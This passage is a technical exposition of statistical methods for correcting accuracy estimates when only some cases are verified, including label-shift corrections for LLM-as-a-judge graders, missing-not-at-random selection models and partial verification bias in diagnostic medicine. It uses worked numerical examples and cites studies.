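A pass-or-fail mark discards information if the classifier can also give probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use those probabilities in a method based on expectation maximization, a general procedure for fitting models with missing data. Let g(y | x) be the probability of class y from a classifier trained on the trusted set. If the pool's class shares were known, Bayes' rule would give the corrected probability of each class as

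p(y | x) = [p(y)/q(y)] g(y | x) / Σ [p(y′)/q(y′)] g(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. Since the shares are unknown, the method alternates between two steps:

1. Start with the class shares of the trusted set, and use the formula to adjust the probabilities for every case in the pool.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities over the pool to get new class shares, and return to step 1 until the shares stop changing.

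Suppose the grader's mark is the only input. In the trusted set, 82% of passed answers and 11% of rejected answers are right. Averaging these rates over the pool, where 27% of answers passed, gives a first estimate of 30% right. The next rounds give 22%, 17% and 15%, and the estimate settles at 10%, the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Each round makes the pool's marks more probable under the model, until the predicted pass rate equals the observed one.

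The two methods can give different estimates when the inputs are richer. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on an artificial dataset with two equally common classes, then applied it to test sets with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average and the matrix method 18.1%. Adjusting the network's probabilities raised its accuracy on that test set from 90.1% to 93.6%. On three medical datasets where the true share was 20%, their method estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, while the matrix method estimated 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%.

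The comparison probably understates how well the matrix method can perform, because Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new cases. Expectation maximization, however, needs reasonably accurate probabilities. A language model whose confidence scores are 99% for most of its marks would be a poor source of them without further calibration.

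### Which corrections stay unbiased

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares five estimates of the share of right answers. The raw pass rate does not use the trusted set. Each of the other four relies on a different quantity being the same in the trusted set and the pool. The table applies all five to the grader above and to the paper's simulated judge from the first section, which passes 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, in a pool where half the answers are right. The figures are the values the estimates approach in large samples.

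| Estimate | What must match | Grader above (truth 10%) | Simulation, trusted set 25% right (truth 50%) | Simulation, trusted set 75% right (truth 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Pass rate and share right, within the pool | 27% | 60% | 60% |
| Trusted labels alone | Share right | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Judge's average error | 22% | 40% | 60% |
| Conditional calibration | Chance that an answer is right, given its mark | 30% | 32% | 66% |
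| Rogan-Gladen | Judge's error rates, given the truth | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Only Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased under label shift, and the paper's 10,000 simulated repetitions are consistent with this. It is exactly unbiased only when a and b are known exactly. When they are estimated, some bias remains, but it shrinks as the trusted set grows. The paper shows that if a and b are equal and half of the trusted examples are right, this bias is smaller than the raw pass rate's once there are more than roughly 2a/(2a − 1)² trusted labels. That is about 3 labels for a judge that is 90% accurate and 110 for one that is 55% accurate.

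Conditional calibration is the covariate-shift correction of the previous section, with the mark as the only recorded input. It gives 30% where the label-shift correction gives 10%. The marks and the trusted labels cannot show which is right, but a few labels from the pool could. If an expert checked 20 passed answers drawn at random from the pool, about 16 would be correct under the covariate-shift assumption and about 7 under label shift.

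The paper also tested Rogan-Gladen on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero, and between 95% and 99% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate. But each trial put a random 10% of the votes in the trusted set and the rest in the test set, so the two had the same class balance apart from chance. The evidence for robustness to label shift therefore comes only from the proof and the simulation, which both assume that the judge's error rates stay fixed.

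The noise that the correction adds can outweigh the bias it removes. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw scores never ranked the six models correctly, while the corrected scores did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, the raw scores ranked them correctly in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in only 46%. When the trusted share rose from 10% to 40%, GPT-4.1's corrected scores did better than its raw scores, ranking the models correctly in 75% of trials compared with 61%.

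If the trusted set is a random sample of the pool, Rogan-Gladen is a poor choice. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference then has a strictly smaller variance in large samples. For 500 answers drawn at random from the pool in the example, their formulas give a standard error of about 1.8 points for prediction-powered inference and 2.6 for Rogan-Gladen. Using the 500 labels alone would give 1.3, and a version of prediction-powered inference that adjusts the weight given to the grader's marks would give 1.2.

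Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed an estimator with the lowest large-sample variance that is possible under label shift, within a broad class of estimators. For an average label, it has the same form as prediction-powered inference, but with class weights on the correction:

(1/N) Σ ŷ over the pool + (1/n) Σ w(y)(y − ŷ) over the trusted set.

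Here ŷ is a number computed from the input, chosen so that its average among cases with true label y equals y. If the mark is the only input in the grader example, ŷ must be 8/7 for a passed answer and −2/7 for a rejected one. Then ŷ averages 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1 over right answers and 0 over wrong ones. Its average over the pool is 0.27 × 8/7 − 0.73 × 2/7 = 10%, so in this case the method reduces to Rogan-Gladen. With more informative inputs, the method can be more precise.

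The method also works for continuous labels, such as scores, where no finite error matrix exists. It starts with a guess at the weights w(y), uses the guess to estimate them from the data, then uses the estimate to compute the average. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the estimated weights approach the true ones even if the first guess and the prediction model are both wrong. A poor prediction model can still keep the estimator from reaching the lowest variance. The guarantees also assume label shift, so they do not cover a change in what right or wrong answers look like.

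### When the error rates change as well

If the trusted answers are easy and the pool's are hard, the grader's error rates may not carry over. Suppose that on the harder pool the grader passes only 70% of right answers and rejects only 60% of wrong ones. With 10% of the answers right, the pass rate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 43%. An analyst who still uses 90% and 80% gets

(0.43 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 33%,

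more than three times the true share. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 38%. A pass rate of 43% is entirely possible for a grader with the old error rates, so the result gives no warning.

If a′ and b′ are the true rates in the pool, the error in the estimate is

[ (1 − θ)(b − b′) − θ(a − a′) ] / (a + b − 1).

A grader that passes more wrong answers pushes the estimate up, and one that rejects more right answers pushes it down. Both rates fell by 20 points in the example, so the two effects would cancel if half the pool were right. When fewer than half the answers are right, the first effect is larger, and the corrected estimate overstates the accuracy of the model that wrote them. This matters especially for pools of hard questions, because models tend to get fewer of them right.

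*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured how much a judge's error rates can vary between the models it grades. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so it could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma 3's. The differences were much smaller on mathematics. In one biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for one of them led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, scores corrected with shared error rates were more biased than the raw scores.

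Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the label-shift assumption without labels from the pool. The analyst weights the trusted cases by the estimated class weights and compares their inputs with the pool's. If the assumption holds, the two should differ only by sampling error. The comparison has to use features other than the mark, because the weights already make the marks match. In the example, if hard answers are longer or cover different topics, the comparison could show that the weighted trusted set has too few of them. The check cannot detect a difference in difficulty that doesn't affect the recorded features.

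If each answer's difficulty is recorded, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating the error rates separately for each difficulty group, correcting within groups and then combining the results. With the rates for hard answers, the example gives the correct result, (0.43 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.30 = 10%. But J has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3, and even with 250 right and 250 wrong hard answers in the trusted set, the standard error would be about 9.5 percentage points. If experts can verify that many hard answers, it would be better for them to label 500 drawn at random from the pool and average those labels directly, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

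## When cases are verified because of a difficulty nobody recorded

Recording which answers are hard helps only if the hard answers that teachers verify resemble the ones they don't. Suppose that in the running example, teachers can check half of the 4,000 hard answers but give up on the other half because the arguments are too tangled. The records show which answers are hard, but not which are checkable. The grader mismarks 10% of the checkable answers and 50% of the uncheckable ones, so its error rate on hard answers is still 30%.

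| | Easy | Hard, checkable | Hard, uncheckable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the pool | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong marks in the pool | 300 (5%) | 200 (10%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Answers verified | 450 | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Wrong marks expected among them | 22.5 | 5 | 0 | 27.5 (5.5%) |

Reweighting by recorded difficulty gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%, less than half the true rate of 15%. The weights are the same as before, so inspecting them would not reveal the error.

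Let k be the grader's error rate on uncheckable hard answers divided by its rate on checkable ones. The pool's error rate is then

0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × (10% × k) = 5% + 2% · k.

Reweighting assumes that k = 1. In the example, k is 5, but no uncheckable answer has a trusted label, so the 500 verified answers contain no information about k.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the relevant distinction in 1976. As Ahfock and McLachlan (2019) restate it in *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning*, labels are missing at random if the probability of the pattern of missing labels that occurred is the same whatever the missing labels are. For a single case, in the notation used so far, this becomes

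P(S = 1 | x, ỹ, y) = P(S = 1 | x, ỹ).

If the two sides differ, the labels are missing not at random. "Random" is a technical term here, so the labels were still missing at random when the teachers preferred easy answers and recorded which ones were easy, even though their choices followed a pattern.

*Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Labels are missing at random if doctors are less likely to label poor-quality scans and the recorded features show that quality, but missing not at random if doctors label sick patients first. In the running example, the teachers decide what to skip without looking at the true label, but they skip answers that the grader often mismarks. Given the grader's mark, the true label is determined by whether that mark is wrong, so verification is related to the true label even among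 hard answers with the same mark.

The distinction matters because it determines whether an analyst can ignore the selection process. Let θ stand for the parameters that describe the data and φ for those that describe how people choose cases to verify. If labels are missing at random, the probability of everything the analyst observes splits into two factors:

p(S | observed data; φ) · p(observed data; θ).

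If φ and θ are also unrelated, the first factor contains no information about θ, and the analyst can drop it. Statisticians then call the selection ignorable. If labels are missing not at random, the first factor depends on the missing labels, so the analyst has to average over their possible values and can no longer separate the two factors.

### Experts who leave hard cases unlabeled

Ahfock and McLachlan looked for a link between difficulty and missing labels in three medical datasets. In the first, experts sorted 11,792 cells into groups and left 333 unassigned. In the second, three obstetricians classed fetal heart recordings as normal, pathological or suspect, and Ahfock and McLachlan treated the 268 suspect recordings in a subset of 670 as unlabeled. In the third, seven doctors judged 152 videos of intestinal lesions, and the 24 lesions on which fewer than six doctors agreed counted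 as unlabeled.

They used entropy to estimate how uncertain each case's class was, given its recorded features. Entropy is zero when one class is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. Averaged on a log-odds scale, it was about 0.4% of its maximum for labeled cells and 37% for unlabeled ones. The figures were 0.8% and 13% for the heart recordings and 9% and 45% for the lesions.

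Labels can be missing at random even when a case's difficulty affects its chance of being labeled. Ahfock and McLachlan model that chance as a function of entropy, which they compute from the recorded features, so the labels stay missing at random. Ignoring the pattern of missing labels still gives the right answer in large samples, but it wastes information, because the pattern shows where the classes overlap. In a simulation with 500 cases, they gave a clear case a 73% chance of a label and a case on the boundary between classes about an 8% chance. A method that modeled this pattern classified new cases more accurately than one that ignored it.

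Raters' confusion causes a more serious problem when it comes from something they saw that was not recorded. The cell experts drew their groups on the same measurements the model used, so missing at random is plausible there. The obstetricians looked at full recordings, but the model had only two summary scores. If they hesitated over a detail related to the fetus's condition that the scores don't capture, the labels are missing not at random.

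Recent medical papers describe this situation as normal. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies the prediction of acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms, where doctors order the confirming test partly because of clinical information the model does not receive. After a cardiac arrest, doctors' judgments about a patient's prospects affect whether anyone observes a recovery. Those judgments may rest on bedside observations that nobody measured, so *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the assumptions needed to fill in the missing outcomes as hard to justify. Medicine has a long literature on the related problem of partial verification bias.

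### Why the trusted labels cannot test the assumption

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, show where the information runs out. Let α(y) be the share of all cases that have label y and are verified, and π(y) the chance that a case with label y is verified. The share of cases with label y is then

P(y) = α(y) / π(y).

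The data determine α(y) but not π(y). The values of π(y) can be any probabilities for which the resulting shares add up to 1. The table applies this to the hard answers in the running example, where the two labels are correct and wrong marks.

| Among hard answers | If labels are missing at random | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a wrong mark is verified | 1.25% | 0.42% |
| Chance that a correct mark is verified | 1.25% | 1.61% |
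| Wrong marks | 10% | 30% |
| Verified and wrong | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Verified and correct | 1.125% | 1.125% |

The analyst can observe only the last two rows, which are the same in both columns. A larger trusted set collected in the same way would make the estimates of those rows more precise but would still not favor either column. The same construction works for any dataset with overlap. The analyst can always suppose that the unverified cases have the same labels, on average, as verified cases with the same recorded features, so every such dataset is consistent with missing at random.

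A test needs something from outside the trusted set, such as a second source of truth for the skipped cases or an extra assumption. The lesion data have a second source, since tissue analysis established each lesion's class independently of the doctors' votes. Sportisse and colleagues rely on an assumption instead. Their statistical test of whether labels are missing not at random assumes that the chance a case is labeled depends only on its class. If that chance also depends on unrecorded difficulty, passing the test is no reassurance.

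The same divide appears in Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, which concerns the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any algorithm can reach. The data determine those combinations exactly if labels are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of a label, but give only a range if nothing is assumed about how cases are selected for labeling.

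### Heckman's selection model

One remedy is to model how cases are selected. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) treated the bias from a selected sample as the result of omitting a variable from a regression. He applied the idea to women's labor supply, where researchers know the wages only of women who work, and whatever leads a woman to work may also be related to the wage she could earn.

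The model has two equations. The outcome is y = xβ + u, and a case enters the sample if zγ + v is above zero. Here x and z are recorded variables, β and γ are coefficients, and u and v are unrecorded influences that follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions). The standard deviation of v is set to 1, that of u is σ, and their correlation is ρ. Among the selected cases, the average outcome is

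E[y | x, z, S = 1] = xβ + ρσ · λ(zγ),

where λ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t divided by the area to its left. The less likely a case was to enter the sample, the larger λ is. The method first estimates γ from all cases by predicting which ones were selected. It then computes λ for each selected case and includes it in the regression as an extra variable, which removes the bias if the model is right.

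For a yes-or-no outcome such as a wrong mark, the analyst can use a version with a threshold in both equations. Teachers verified 1.25% of the hard answers and should find 10% of the marks they checked to be wrong. When people verify so few cases, even a modest correlation ρ changes the estimate greatly. If ρ is zero, an estimated 10% of all hard answers have wrong marks. The estimate rises to about 15% if ρ is −0.1 and to 57% if ρ is −0.5. The true figure of 30% corresponds to a ρ of about −0.28.

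To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Having children might affect whether a woman works but not the wage she could earn. In the running example, the number of answers waiting on a given day might affect how many the teachers verify but not how well the grader does. Without such a variable, λ is just a curved function of the same features that predict the outcome, so the correction depends entirely on the curve's exact shape, and the estimates tend to be imprecise.

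Even if scores are assumed to follow a bell curve, the verified scores do not always determine the average. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, note that counterexamples are easy to find when selection follows a logistic curve. One counterexample compares two cases in which scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the first, the average is 0 and teachers verify a score y with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.5 − y)), so they favor high scores. In the second, the average is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(y − 0.5)), so they favor low ones. Both cases produce the same distribution of verified scores and the same share of scores verified, so no amount of this data would reveal whether the average is 0 or 1. Heckman's model uses a normal curve for selection instead, but it would still misdescribe the running example,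 where the hidden factor sharply divides answers into checkable and uncheckable ones.

### Differences between decision makers

When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their method uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and lets an algorithm choose which of them to detain, so everyone the algorithm releases has a known outcome.

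Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assigned decision maker as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects who gets a label but is unrelated to what the label would be. If a patient and a hurried teacher each receive a random batch of hard answers, the estimated share of wrong marks is

(difference in the share verified and found wrong) / (difference in the share verified).

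To see when this works, suppose teachers can verify some of the tangled answers with enough effort. The grader still errs on 10% of the plain hard answers and 50% of the tangled ones, so the right result is 30%.

| Patient teacher verifies (plain, tangled) | Hurried teacher verifies (plain, tangled) | Estimated share of wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 40% | 60%, 20% | 30% |
| 80%, 20% | 40%, 10% | 18% |
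| 80%, 0% | 40%, 0% | 10% |

In the first row, the patient teacher verifies 60% of the batch and the hurried one 40%, and they find wrong marks in 14% and 8% of the whole batch. The estimated error rate is (14 − 8)/(60 − 40) = 30%, although the error rates among the answers they verify are only 23% and 20%. The estimate is correct because patience raises the chance of verification by the same 20 percentage points for both kinds of answer. Chen, Li and Mao prove that the formula is right exactly when, across all the unrecorded kinds of case, the decision maker's effect on whether a case gets a label is uncorrelated with the chance of each label. They consider this assumption too strong for most uses. In the last row, which matches the running example, no teacher verifies a tangled answer and the instrument does not help.

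Random assignment alone still gives a range for the true share of wrong marks. In the first row, the patient teacher found wrong marks in 14% of the batch and left 40% unverified, so the true share is between 14% and 54%. The hurried teacher's results give a range of 8% to 68%, which doesn't narrow the first. The range would not be valid if the school sent the most tangled answers to its most patient teacher.

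Researchers who use instruments often settle for a less ambitious result. If the patient teacher would verify every answer that the hurried one would, the formula gives the error rate among the answers that only the patient teacher would verify, which is 18% in the second row. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, questions even a weaker form of this condition. In one study Mungan cites, radiologists who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, which suggests that they differed in skill as well as in caution. Mungan proves that decision makers violate the weaker condition if their evidence is equally informative in both directions and they have no strong leaning toward one decision. Such violations are hard to detect because each case usually goes to only one person. Among teachers, an algebra specialist and a geometry specialist may verify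 different answers even if they verify the same number.

A randomized trial can narrow the range further. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) uses a lending example to explain a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If a loan officer approved an application that an AI system would have rejected, the repayment record shows which was right, but if the officer rejected one that the system would have approved, no record exists. When such rejections are common, the range for the system's performance is wide. If applications are randomly divided between a strict and a permissive lending policy, the method combines repayment records from both and gives a narrower range than the permissive policy alone would.

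Consistent decisions can sometimes replace the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. When a model predicted less than a 5% chance that staff would investigate a call, the researchers recorded the staff's negative judgment as the true label. This method assumes that experts who consistently agree are right, and it does not correct for unrecorded information in the remaining cases. It is also suitable only where declining a case is a judgment about it, which excludes teachers who skip a tangled answer without deciding whether it is correct.

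### Shadow variables

Miao and colleagues use a different kind of extra variable, a shadow variable Z that is known for every case. Z must be related to the true label among cases with the same x, and unrelated to verification once x and the true label are fixed. In their example, a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, some teachers did not return their assessments, but a parent's report was available for every child. The parent's report probably resembles the teacher's, and it is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds, given what the teacher thinks of the child.

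When Z and the label each have two values, the model has five unknowns. Three describe how often the combinations of Z and label occur, and two are the chances of verification given each label. The observed data give five independent equations, and Miao and colleagues cite a proof that the solution is unique.

The label-shift correction in the previous section is a special case in which the grader's mark is the shadow variable. Sportisse and colleagues use all of a case's features as the shadow variable. In the running example, the grader's mark cannot be the shadow variable, because the grader is less accurate on the answers that teachers skip.

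Adding a second grader might improve the estimate. Suppose that on verified hard answers it disagrees with 80% of the first grader's wrong marks and 20% of the correct ones, and that these rates also hold for the answers teachers skip. If the two graders disagree on 38% of all hard answers, the estimated share of wrong marks is (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 30%. But if the same tangled arguments mislead both graders, the second might disagree with only 40% of the first one's wrong marks on uncheckable answers. They would then disagree on 28% of hard answers, and the estimate would fall to 13%. Two language models trained on similar data could easily share mistakes like this.

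Even a valid shadow variable may carry too little information to determine a single answer. A pass-or-fail mark, for example, cannot in general determine how often three grades occur. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong accept such weak shadow variables and compute the range of answers the variables allow. They had language models read customer-service conversations and judge how satisfied each customer was, then used these judgments to estimate the average rating when some customers gave none. The resulting ranges were about 89% narrower than ranges computed without the judgments. The midpoints of these ranges had around 41% less error than estimates from standard methods for labels missing not at random.

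These experiments combined real conversations with partly simulated data. Once the actual rating was known, the models' judgments added little or nothing to predictions of which customers would give a rating, which supports the main assumption. This check cannot be run in ordinary use because it requires knowing how customers who gave no rating would have rated.

### Putting limits on the unknown ratio

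Sensitivity analysis leaves k unknown and reports how the result changes with it.

| k | Grader's error rate on uncheckable answers | Error rate in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 100% | 25% |

The formula assumes that half of the hard answers are uncheckable. Teachers could estimate that share by counting the ones they skip. The estimate also has sampling error, which grows with k because the analyst multiplies the result from only 50 hard answers by a larger number. Even if the analyst knew that k was 5, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points.

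*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits a difference instead of a ratio. It assumes that the chance of an outcome differs by no more than a stated amount between unselected and selected cases with the same recorded features. If d is how much higher the grader's error rate is on unverified hard answers than on verified ones, the running example's error rate is 7% + 0.395 · d, where 0.395 is the unverified hard answers' share of the pool. The true d is about 20 percentage points, which again gives 15%. With this version, the analyst does not need to know how many answers are uncheckable.

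The method is most useful when a decision depends on a threshold. If a school would use the grader only if its error rate is below 10%, the decision changes at k = 2.5, and the teachers can discuss whether a ratio that large is plausible. Rambachan and colleagues call the corresponding point in their analysis the breakdown level. They applied their analysis to personal loans at a large Australian bank, which knows who defaults only among applicants who received a loan. An analysis that ignored unrecorded differences would suggest that a credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants. They calculated how large those differences would have to be for the accuracy gap between income groups to disappear.

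Some conclusions do not depend on the missing labels. Liu and colleagues show that they can construct a replacement for an existing yes-or-no algorithm when the data rule it out as one of the best available. The replacement is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be. This holds for particular measures of accuracy and fairness.

In most cases, though, the conclusion depends on the range the analyst chooses for k, and the trusted labels are a poor guide to that range. The grader is wrong twice as often on checkable hard answers as on easy ones, so an analyst might assume that the unrecorded difference is no larger than the recorded one and set the range at 1 to 2. The reported error rate would then be between 7% and 9%, far below the true 15%. If a more expert checker could provide trusted labels for a random sample of the answers that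 teachers skipped, those labels would be a better basis for the range.

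## What medicine learned from checking only some patients

Medical researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, which serves as the trusted label. Biopsies are costly and invasive, so most patients who test positive get one and most who test negative do not. Measuring the test's accuracy only on patients who had the reference standard causes an error called partial verification bias.

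Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give an extreme example. In a study of 1,366 children, pain in the lower right abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% for appendicitis and a specificity of only 5%, meaning that 96% of the children with appendicitis had the pain, but so did 95% of those without appendicitis. The pain looks useless as a sign because every child in the study had undergone surgery to remove the appendix, and surgeons seldom operate on a child without this pain. The study left out the many children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis, which lowered the specificity, and any who had appendicitis without the pain, which raised the sensitivity.

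*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who described "work-up bias" in 1978. A work-up is the set of further examinations a doctor orders. Begg and Greenes called it verification bias in 1983 and published the correction that most later work builds on. Researchers added "partial" to distinguish it from differential verification bias, which can arise when some patients get one reference standard, such as a biopsy, and others get another, such as a year or two of follow-up.

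### The Begg-Greenes correction

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test. Doctors biopsy 180 of the 200 who test positive and 80 of the 800 who test negative.

| | Test positive | Test negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Biopsied and diseased | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Biopsied and healthy | 90 | 72 | 162 |
| Estimated diseased among all patients | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Estimated healthy among all patients | 100 | 720 | 820 |

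Among the biopsied patients, the test's sensitivity is 90/98 = 92% and its specificity is 72/162 = 44%. The correction starts from the share of biopsied patients who are diseased, which is 50% for those who tested positive and 10% for those who tested negative. Applying these shares to all 200 patients who tested positive and all 800 who tested negative gives the last two rows of the table. The corrected sensitivity is 100/180 = 56% and the corrected specificity is 720/820 = 88%. The test is therefore poor at finding disease and good at clearing healthy people, the reverse of how it looked among the biopsied patients.

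With T = 1 for a positive test, T = 0 for a negative one and D = 1 for disease, Bayes' rule gives the general formula for sensitivity as

P(T = 1) P(D = 1 | T = 1, S = 1) / Σ P(T = t) P(D = 1 | T = t, S = 1),

where the sum runs over both test results. The formula assumes that disease status is missing at random given the test result, so that 10% of the unbiopsied negative patients are diseased too. As in the covariate-shift correction, a biopsied positive patient stands for 200/180 = 1.1 patients and a biopsied negative one for 800/80 = 10. The Rogan-Gladen correction would not work here, because it needs the sensitivity and specificity among verified cases to hold for everyone.

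Both before and after the correction, a positive result means a 50% chance of disease and a negative result means a 10% chance. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that these percentages are biased too if doctors considered more than the test result when deciding who should have a biopsy.

The correction makes the sensitivity estimate less precise, raising its standard error from about 3 percentage points to about 9 and giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 71%. About nine-tenths of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the 80 biopsies of patients who tested negative, because each of the eight diseased patients found among them counts as ten.

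### Spectrum bias

Ransohoff and Feinstein's 1978 paper also described another problem, now usually called spectrum bias, in which the patients in a study are unlike those who will take the test in practice. A study might compare people with advanced disease to healthy volunteers, groups that Kohn and colleagues call the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". If the study verified everyone, it would have no partial verification bias, but it would still overstate the test's accuracy.

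*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's accuracy depends on which patients are tested. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and tests misclassify people close to the diagnostic threshold more often than people far from it. A study with few borderline patients therefore finds few errors. In the paper's hypothetical example, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and on controls from its orthopedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time under the first pair of figures and 50% under the second.

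Such studies often recruit diseased and healthy people separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, notes that this tends to select people whose true status is more clear-cut than in clinical practice. A trusted set made up of easy-to-label examples has the same problem. The Begg-Greenes correction would not fix this, because it adjusts only for how many patients have each test result. If the biopsied patients are clearer cases than the other patients with the same test result, the 10% and 50% figures may both be wrong.

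### How much the correction changes in real studies

*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reanalyzes two older datasets that statisticians often use to compare corrections, one on liver scans for cancer and one on diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Alonzo applied the Begg-Greenes correction to emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test of the heart under strain. Among more recent studies, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) covers breast cytology, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) covers prostate screening.

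| Test | Cases | Verified | Sensitivity, before and after correction | Specificity, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver scan | 650 | 344 | 90%, 84% | 63%, 74% |
| Diaphanography | 900 | 88 | 79%, 29% | 80%, 97% |
| Stress echocardiogram | 487 | 78 | 74%, 24% | 65%, 94% |
| Breast cytology | 1,613 | 943 | 97%, 86% | 99.8%, 99.8% |
| Prostate MRI | 403 | 166 | 88%, 88% | 51%, 79% |

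The corrected figures may not be close to the truth. In the echocardiogram study, doctors verified 63% of the patients who tested positive but only 7% of those who tested negative. Of the 28 verified negative patients, 15 had coronary disease, so the correction assumes that 54% of all 407 negative patients had it. If doctors ordered the invasive follow-up test mainly for negative patients with other worrying signs, the true share was lower than 54%, and the true sensitivity was higher than the corrected figure of 24%.

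The breast study offers a way to check this kind of assumption. El Chamieh and colleagues used records of 1,820 breast tumors from a French cancer center, where a cytologist had examined cells drawn from each tumor with a fine needle. Doctors usually took a tissue sample, the reference standard, only if the cytology, imaging or physical examination looked worrying. They followed most of the other patients with breast imaging for 18 months. The table leaves out 154 tumors with suspect cytology results and 53 with too little material.

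Tissue samples from 139 tumors with negative cytology showed cancer in 24 (17%). The Begg-Greenes correction applied that rate to the 632 cytology-negative tumors without a tissue sample, which added 109 missed cancers and lowered the estimated sensitivity to 86%. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing diagnoses many times from a statistical model, gave 87%, although the model also used age, tumor size and imaging grade. But follow-up of 472 of those 632 tumors found only one cancer, whereas the correction implies about 82.

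Follow-up is less reliable than a tissue sample, but it would have had to miss about 80 cancers for the correction to be right. More likely, doctors chose the tumors that worried them, partly for reasons that are not in the records. If so, the true sensitivity is probably closer to the uncorrected 97% than to the corrected 86%.

Day and colleagues compared three screening tests for prostate cancer in 403 men from the general population: MRI, ultrasound and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Any man with at least one positive result was advised to have a biopsy. Correcting for the missing biopsies raised the specificity of all three tests, from 51% to 79% for MRI, 49% to 78% for ultrasound and 81% to 92% for PSA. Sensitivity changed by at most about one percentage point for each test.

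The stable sensitivities depend on a single patient. Only one of the men who were negative on all three tests had a biopsy, which was done because a computer program had flagged a lesion on his scan. He did not have significant cancer, so the correction counted the other 220 as not having it either. If 2% of these men had cancer, MRI's sensitivity would be about 71% instead of 88%. If the one biopsy had found cancer, the correction would have counted all of them as having it, and MRI's sensitivity would have been about 7%.

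### Corrections that depend on a few missed cases

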